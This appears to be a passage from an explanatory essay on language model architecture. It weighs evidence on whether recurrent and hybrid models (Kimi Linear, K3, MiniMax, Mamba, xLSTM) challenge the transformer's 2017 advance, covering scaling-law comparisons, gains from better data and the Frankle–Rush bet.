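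Zhang and colleagues trained this model and a full-attention model with the same recipe, and the hybrid did better on every task they evaluated. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, *Kimi Linear* reports scores of 51.0 for the hybrid and 47.2 for full attention. A hybrid with an earlier recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, scored 47.9, so most of the gain came from the choice of recurrence. The hybrid's cache was up to 75% smaller, as expected when only a quarter of the layers keep one, and it generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

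This is good evidence that recurrence can replace most of the attention in a transformer, but not that it can replace all of it. According to the same paper, purely recurrent models still struggle with precise retrieval and exact copying, which holds them back in uses such as working with large code repositories.

Other developers have adopted similar layouts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model with the same recurrent layer and three-to-one ratio. The paper also reports that, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H combines Mamba with full attention, according to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). Google's Gemma 3, which the survey also classes as a hybrid,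 has no recurrence, and five of every six of its layers use attention restricted to nearby tokens.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. K3 has 69 recurrent layers and 24 full-attention layers, still close to a three-to-one ratio. In its release post, Moonshot ranked K3 behind the strongest closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, and ahead of the other models it tested.

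K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights as of December 2026, keeps K3's 69 recurrent layers. Kimi describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model learns to predict text. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

K3 and K3.1 Pro show that a model whose sequence mixing is mostly recurrent can compete with the best closed models on at least some tasks, but not how much the recurrence contributes. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but that figure combines the effects of the new layers, a new mixture of experts, and better data and training methods. To isolate the effect of recurrence, Moonshot would have had to train a second model of the same size with full attention, as it did for the much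 smaller Kimi Linear.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese company, had instead dropped recurrent layers. Its MiniMax-01 and M1 models, both from 2025, used seven recurrent layers for every full-attention layer, but M2, released that October, used full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax (2025) explained the decision in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, published on 30 October, the same day as *Kimi Linear*.

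The earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to connect several separate facts. MiniMax built new tests for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in larger models, or what other weaknesses remained. This is a serious objection to all the favourable comparisons, including the one in *Kimi Linear*, because a benchmark can only reveal the weaknesses it tests for.

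MiniMax's other reasons concern engineering. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens. But existing versions often left chips waiting for data, and they lost accuracy when stored at low numerical precision. They also worked poorly with two common ways of saving computation. These are prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when many requests begin with the same text, and speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. All of these problems seemed solvable to MiniMax. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* likewise treats them as limits of current implementations, not of every efficient form of attention.

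The published measurements provide little evidence about recurrence. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with a sliding-window hybrid, in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens. Both scored 99 on two retrieval tests at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72 on a test of finding the most common words. MiniMax made the sliding-window models by retraining existing ones, and suspected that the original training had already set many of their long-range attention patterns. MiniMax also reported the reasoning problem in its recurrent hybrids, but without comparable figures.

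Those hybrids also used an old kind of recurrence, Lightning Attention. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) defines it with a fixed decay, much like RWKV-5. It cannot adjust what it forgets based on the current token or erase what it stored under a particular key, while Kimi Delta Attention can do both. MiniMax's experience is therefore a strong reason not to judge hybrids by small experiments, but it is weaker evidence against current hybrids.

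MiniMax said it was still working on efficient attention. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), by a developer of hybrid models, objects to reading the essay as proof that the whole approach has no future. For its next model, M3, MiniMax turned to sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected earlier tokens. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports that this made prompt processing 9.7 times faster and text generation 15.6 times faster with a million tokens of context.

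### How far the evidence goes

Ivanov argued in *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* (2026) that each alternative is at best one of many incremental improvements to the transformer. Hybrids such as Kimi Linear still contain full attention, so the compute they need still grows with the square of the text's length. Removing full attention from three quarters of the layers only divides that compute by four. Generation speeds up more than fourfold because a smaller cache lets a chip process more texts at once.

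Ivanov accepts that a few pure recurrent models with around 7 billion parameters, such as Codestral Mamba, equal or slightly beat transformers of their size, but he knew of none at the frontier. That absence is weak evidence by itself, because companies may avoid an architecture that their software does not support well or that nobody has yet spent heavily to test. He has more direct evidence from developers of large hybrids. Those who also tried pure Mamba models usually found them worse, and gave this as their reason for keeping some attention. K3, which appeared after Ivanov wrote, makes it harder to treat recurrent layers as a minor addition, but it keeps attention in a quarter of its layers and so does not affect his point about pure models.

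The largest pure recurrent model in the controlled comparisons above is the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2. K3, a hybrid, has about 340 times as many parameters, although it uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. The evidence that recurrent models can work without attention therefore comes from models far smaller than the largest successful hybrids, and those smaller models still have the recall gap.

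Ivanov's survey of the frontier could only cover models whose designs are known, and outsiders often have to guess how closed models work. *Google seemingly solved efficient attention* infers that Gemini 3 Pro uses some more efficient form of attention, but calls the argument speculative. Google used local attention layers to make attention more efficient in Gemma 3, an open model, but Gemini may work differently. A closed model could contain many recurrent layers without anyone outside the company knowing.

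## Does matching today show that the 2017 step was not decisive?

The transformer replaced the LSTM, and the recurrent models that match transformers appeared years after 2017. How decisive the 2017 step was therefore depends on how much the LSTM could have improved and on what researchers would have built without the transformer.

One view is that scaling would have stalled without the transformer. LSTM language models with more than 100 million parameters were rare, and making them larger seemed to help little. If OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on a recurrent GPT-3, the result would have been disappointing, and the field would have kept using small models until someone had a better idea. In 2021, defenders of this view could point out that no recurrent network had scaled well in the four years since the transformer appeared.

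The main objection is that actual history doesn't show what would have happened without the transformer. Because transformers worked, researchers had less reason to look for something else. The answer also depends on whether researchers in the imagined world never thought of attention, or had it and took a few more years to remove the recurrence. Translation systems had combined attention with recurrent networks since 2014, so the second case is much more plausible, and the delay in it would probably have been shorter.

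The four years without a rival also soon became weaker evidence. S4 came out in 2021, and RWKV's developers later trained a recurrent model with 14 billion parameters. They found it on par with transformers of similar size, according to the abstract reproduced in Latent Space (2024), a survey of post-transformer research. So recurrent models can work with more than 100 million parameters, although researchers might still have needed the transformer's example to get past that size.

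### How large was the step from the LSTM?

The figure of 100 million parameters comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared LSTMs with transformers of different sizes. The LSTMs' gains from added parameters were slowing at around that size.

Gundlach and colleagues have since measured the difference in more detail by training three families of models on the same web text: a plain LSTM, a modern transformer, and a transformer with four later refinements reversed. Those refinements were to the activation function, the normalisation, the position signal and the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each training update is. The last column below is calculated from the exponents.

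| Model | Scaling exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Transformer, older components | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

Nearly all of the change in slope came with the move from LSTM to transformer. Later refinements reduced the compute needed for training by a roughly constant factor.

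Because the slopes differ, the compute-equivalent gain depends on the scale at which it is measured. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77 times for the compute budgets of 2017. Extending the lines to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a gain of 352 times for an early-style transformer.

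They estimate that all the improvements they considered together gave a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Because the factors multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the step from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72% of the total. The next largest gain, 3.7-fold, comes from a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data rather than from a change in architecture.

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, the factor of 77 corresponds to a delay of about three years, and the factor of 352 to about four. An LSTM trained on a 2023 budget would then have been about as good as an early-style transformer trained on a typical 2019 budget, and would have kept falling further behind. This calculation leaves out the LSTM's slow training on parallel chips, which would have made the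 delay longer. It also assumes that companies would have kept raising their budgets for a method with worse returns, and that nobody would have improved the LSTM.

The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, because the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than any Gundlach and colleagues used in their scaling experiments. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and their largest LSTM had 20.5 million. A loss of 4.4 corresponds to choosing among about 80 equally likely tokens, which is poor by current standards. When they made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, their total ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with the original 3,360.

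They may also have underestimated the LSTM. They used a single layer, which did better than two at every size they tried but might not in much larger models. They searched for a good learning rate for each architecture separately, but otherwise had little guidance for the LSTM, because hardly anyone has published on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning to scale transformers. Older recipes weren't reliable either. In one check, the loss was 6.5 with the dropout settings recommended in 2017 and 5.9 without them (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training). The LSTM's training signal ran back over only 32 tokens, which can't have helped it learn longer dependencies. On the other hand, the texts were only 128 tokens long, and longer ones would have given the transformer more opportunity to benefit from attention.

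Other results on scaling are mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scale better than LSTMs in modelling speech. But Hestness and colleagues, who did not cite the transformer paper, had reported in late 2017 that the loss of LSTM language models falls along a power law too. Gundlach and colleagues list that work among studies in which the architecture made little difference to the exponent. Researchers could therefore have learned from LSTMs alone that larger models get predictably better, which makes a complete stall less likely.

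Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out later LSTM variants such as xLSTM, which Beck and colleagues found kept up with transformers over a much wider range of compute. The LSTM's poor slope therefore should not be blamed on recurrence in general. The two studies suggest that the transformer was a very large improvement over the LSTM of 2017, and that a different large improvement was possible.

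### Were the parts already there?

Some of that other improvement existed by 2017. James Bradbury and colleagues published the quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN) in 2016. It computes its gates from a few neighbouring tokens rather than from the previous state, so the compute-heavy matrix multiplications can run for all positions at once. Only an entry-by-entry update, which takes little compute, must run in sequence. Tao Lei and colleagues released a similar design, the simple recurrent unit (SRU), in September 2017, three months after the transformer paper. The parallel scan was much older. Feng and colleagues later built competitive small models from little more than simplified LSTMs and GRUs.

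This shows that researchers were already trying to speed up training, had a strong reason to do so, and had found part of the answer. Jonathan Frankle, then a researcher at the AI company MosaicML, told Latent Space in 2023 that Google had designed the transformer for its own AI chips, TPUs, to which recurrent networks were badly suited. Any large company with such chips would have wanted a model that made better use of them.

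But it took seven years to get from the QRNN to Mamba, even with the transformer as a target. Part of the difficulty showed up around 2020, when several groups tried removing the softmax from attention to save computation. Dan Fu of Together AI recalled in his Latent Space talk that the resulting models were often worse, and that a straightforward implementation could also be slower in practice. S4 and Mamba had to overcome both problems. No one knows how much faster this would have gone if transformers had not drawn away talent and money.

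The later recurrent models also depended on the transformer more directly. They kept its layer structure except for attention, and they used training recipes and datasets developed for transformers. Some of them were converted from transformers.

Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, describe one such conversion at Apple. They began with Pythia-1B, a trained transformer with about a billion parameters. Earlier attempts to train a Mamba model directly to imitate a transformer had lost much of the original's performance, so they first trained a linear form of attention to imitate the transformer, then used that as the starting point for a Mamba model with no attention. The converted model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original, a difference in loss of only about 0.01. However, it did worse on some tasks that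 require recall from the prompt.

Other groups have converted much larger models. LoLCATs trains linear attention layers to reproduce the outputs of the original attention layers, and its developers applied it to Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. It closed about 78% of the MMLU gap between models converted by earlier methods and the original models. RWKV's developers put their recurrent layers into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

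These conversions are good evidence that a model without full attention can do most of what a trained transformer does, but each needed a finished transformer to learn from, so they aren't evidence that anyone could have built such a model in 2018. The models that Beck and colleagues trained from scratch are more relevant, but their design and training recipe also came after years of work on transformers.

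### Attention, or what attention made possible?

If models without attention can match transformers, attention may not have been essential. It could have been one way of getting several useful properties at once.

| Model | Year | Trains in parallel | What it keeps or retrieves depends on the content | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1997 | no | yes | small, fixed |
| QRNN | 2016 | mostly | yes | small, fixed |
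| Transformer | 2017 | yes | yes | grows with the text |
| S4 | 2021 | yes | no | larger, fixed |
| Mamba | 2023 | yes | yes | larger, fixed |

The models that did well at language at scale can train in parallel, respond to the content of the text and have plenty of memory, while each of the others lacks at least one of these properties. xLSTM's mLSTM version and the later versions of RWKV fit the same pattern. These models have little else in common with full attention, and Goomba Lab considers the newer recurrent models much more similar to one another than to it.

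On this reading, the decisive insight of 2017 was broader than the formula for attention, and the field could have reached it in more than one way. The QRNN perhaps needed only a larger state. But the table compares models from different years that also differed in size, data and the effort spent on them, so it cannot prove that the missing property limited any one of them. A better test would train QRNNs with and without a larger state, across a wide range of sizes, using modern data and training methods. If the version with the larger state had a scaling slope close to the transformer's, that would be strong evidence that attention was one solution among several.

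None of the other designs has reproduced attention's exact recall, so parallel training and a large, selective memory may explain most, but not all, of the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

### Could better data be the real cause?

Another objection is that architecture gets too much credit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, cut it by a factor of 3.7.

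The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model. The gains from the model and from the data were mostly independent, since adding one effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up models and data, and says large labs have only recently become more willing to change their architectures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from data quality, and that much of the measured gain might come from a few changes that matter more at larger scale.

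None of this shows that the step from LSTM to transformer was small. Patel and Han's comparison starts after that step, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the refinements since 2017 helped little. They trained their LSTMs and transformers on the same text, so better data can't explain the LSTM's poor slope.

The gains from data weaken the broader claim that one architectural insight produced modern AI, because collecting and filtering text contributed a factor of 12 in six years. That factor might be smaller for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large model can absorb more of it and may lose more from strict filtering, because it leaves less text to train on.

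They also warn against reading their figure of 3.7 as the full value of work on models. Much of that work made it possible to use more compute, by keeping training stable and fitting the model onto more chips. The same applies to the 2017 step, since parallel training may have been the main reason companies could spend so much more on a single model.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

Frankle has bet Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, that a "Transformer-like" model will hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Rush took the other side because of S4, but told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that he expected to lose. Forecasters have also favoured Frankle's side. In November 2025, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) about whether transformers would still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 stood at 98%, with only 19 forecasters.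 Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the bet itself, stood at 64% in April 2026.

With less than a month to go, the bet's result may depend on the word "Transformer-like". A colleague of Frankle's said in the Latent Space interview that much of the bet depended on what counts as attention. This has become a practical problem with the success of hybrids, which *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (Ai2, 2026) defines as architectures that mix transformer attention with linear recurrent layers. By that definition, they belong to both families. Kimi K3, for example, has 24 layers of full attention and 69 recurrent ones, so it counts as a transformer if any full attention is enough, but as a recurrent model if it is classified by the majority of its sequence-mixing layers.

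Written definitions help only a little. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, a market on a related question, requires a model to have multi-head self-attention at its core, but people could disagree about whether attention is at the core of a model that uses it in a quarter of its layers. A trader in the market on the bet reported that Rush would count a mixture of experts as a transformer if the experts were transformers, but that does not settle how to count a model with two kinds of layers. If a closed model leads the benchmarks, outsiders may not know what kinds of layers it has.

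How people classify K3's 93 layers also affects what they conclude about 2017. Those who call the model a transformer will see nine years without a real successor, while those who call it mostly recurrent will see the field already moving away from the 2017 paper's central idea, attention without recurrence.

Even a clear win for Frankle would not show that the transformer is the best design. Rush gave two other reasons it might stay dominant. Companies have to plan very large training runs years ahead and cannot risk an untested architecture. Chip makers also build hardware around the model that already works, which makes it harder for other architectures to compete. If he is right, the 2017 step could have been decisive partly because it came first.
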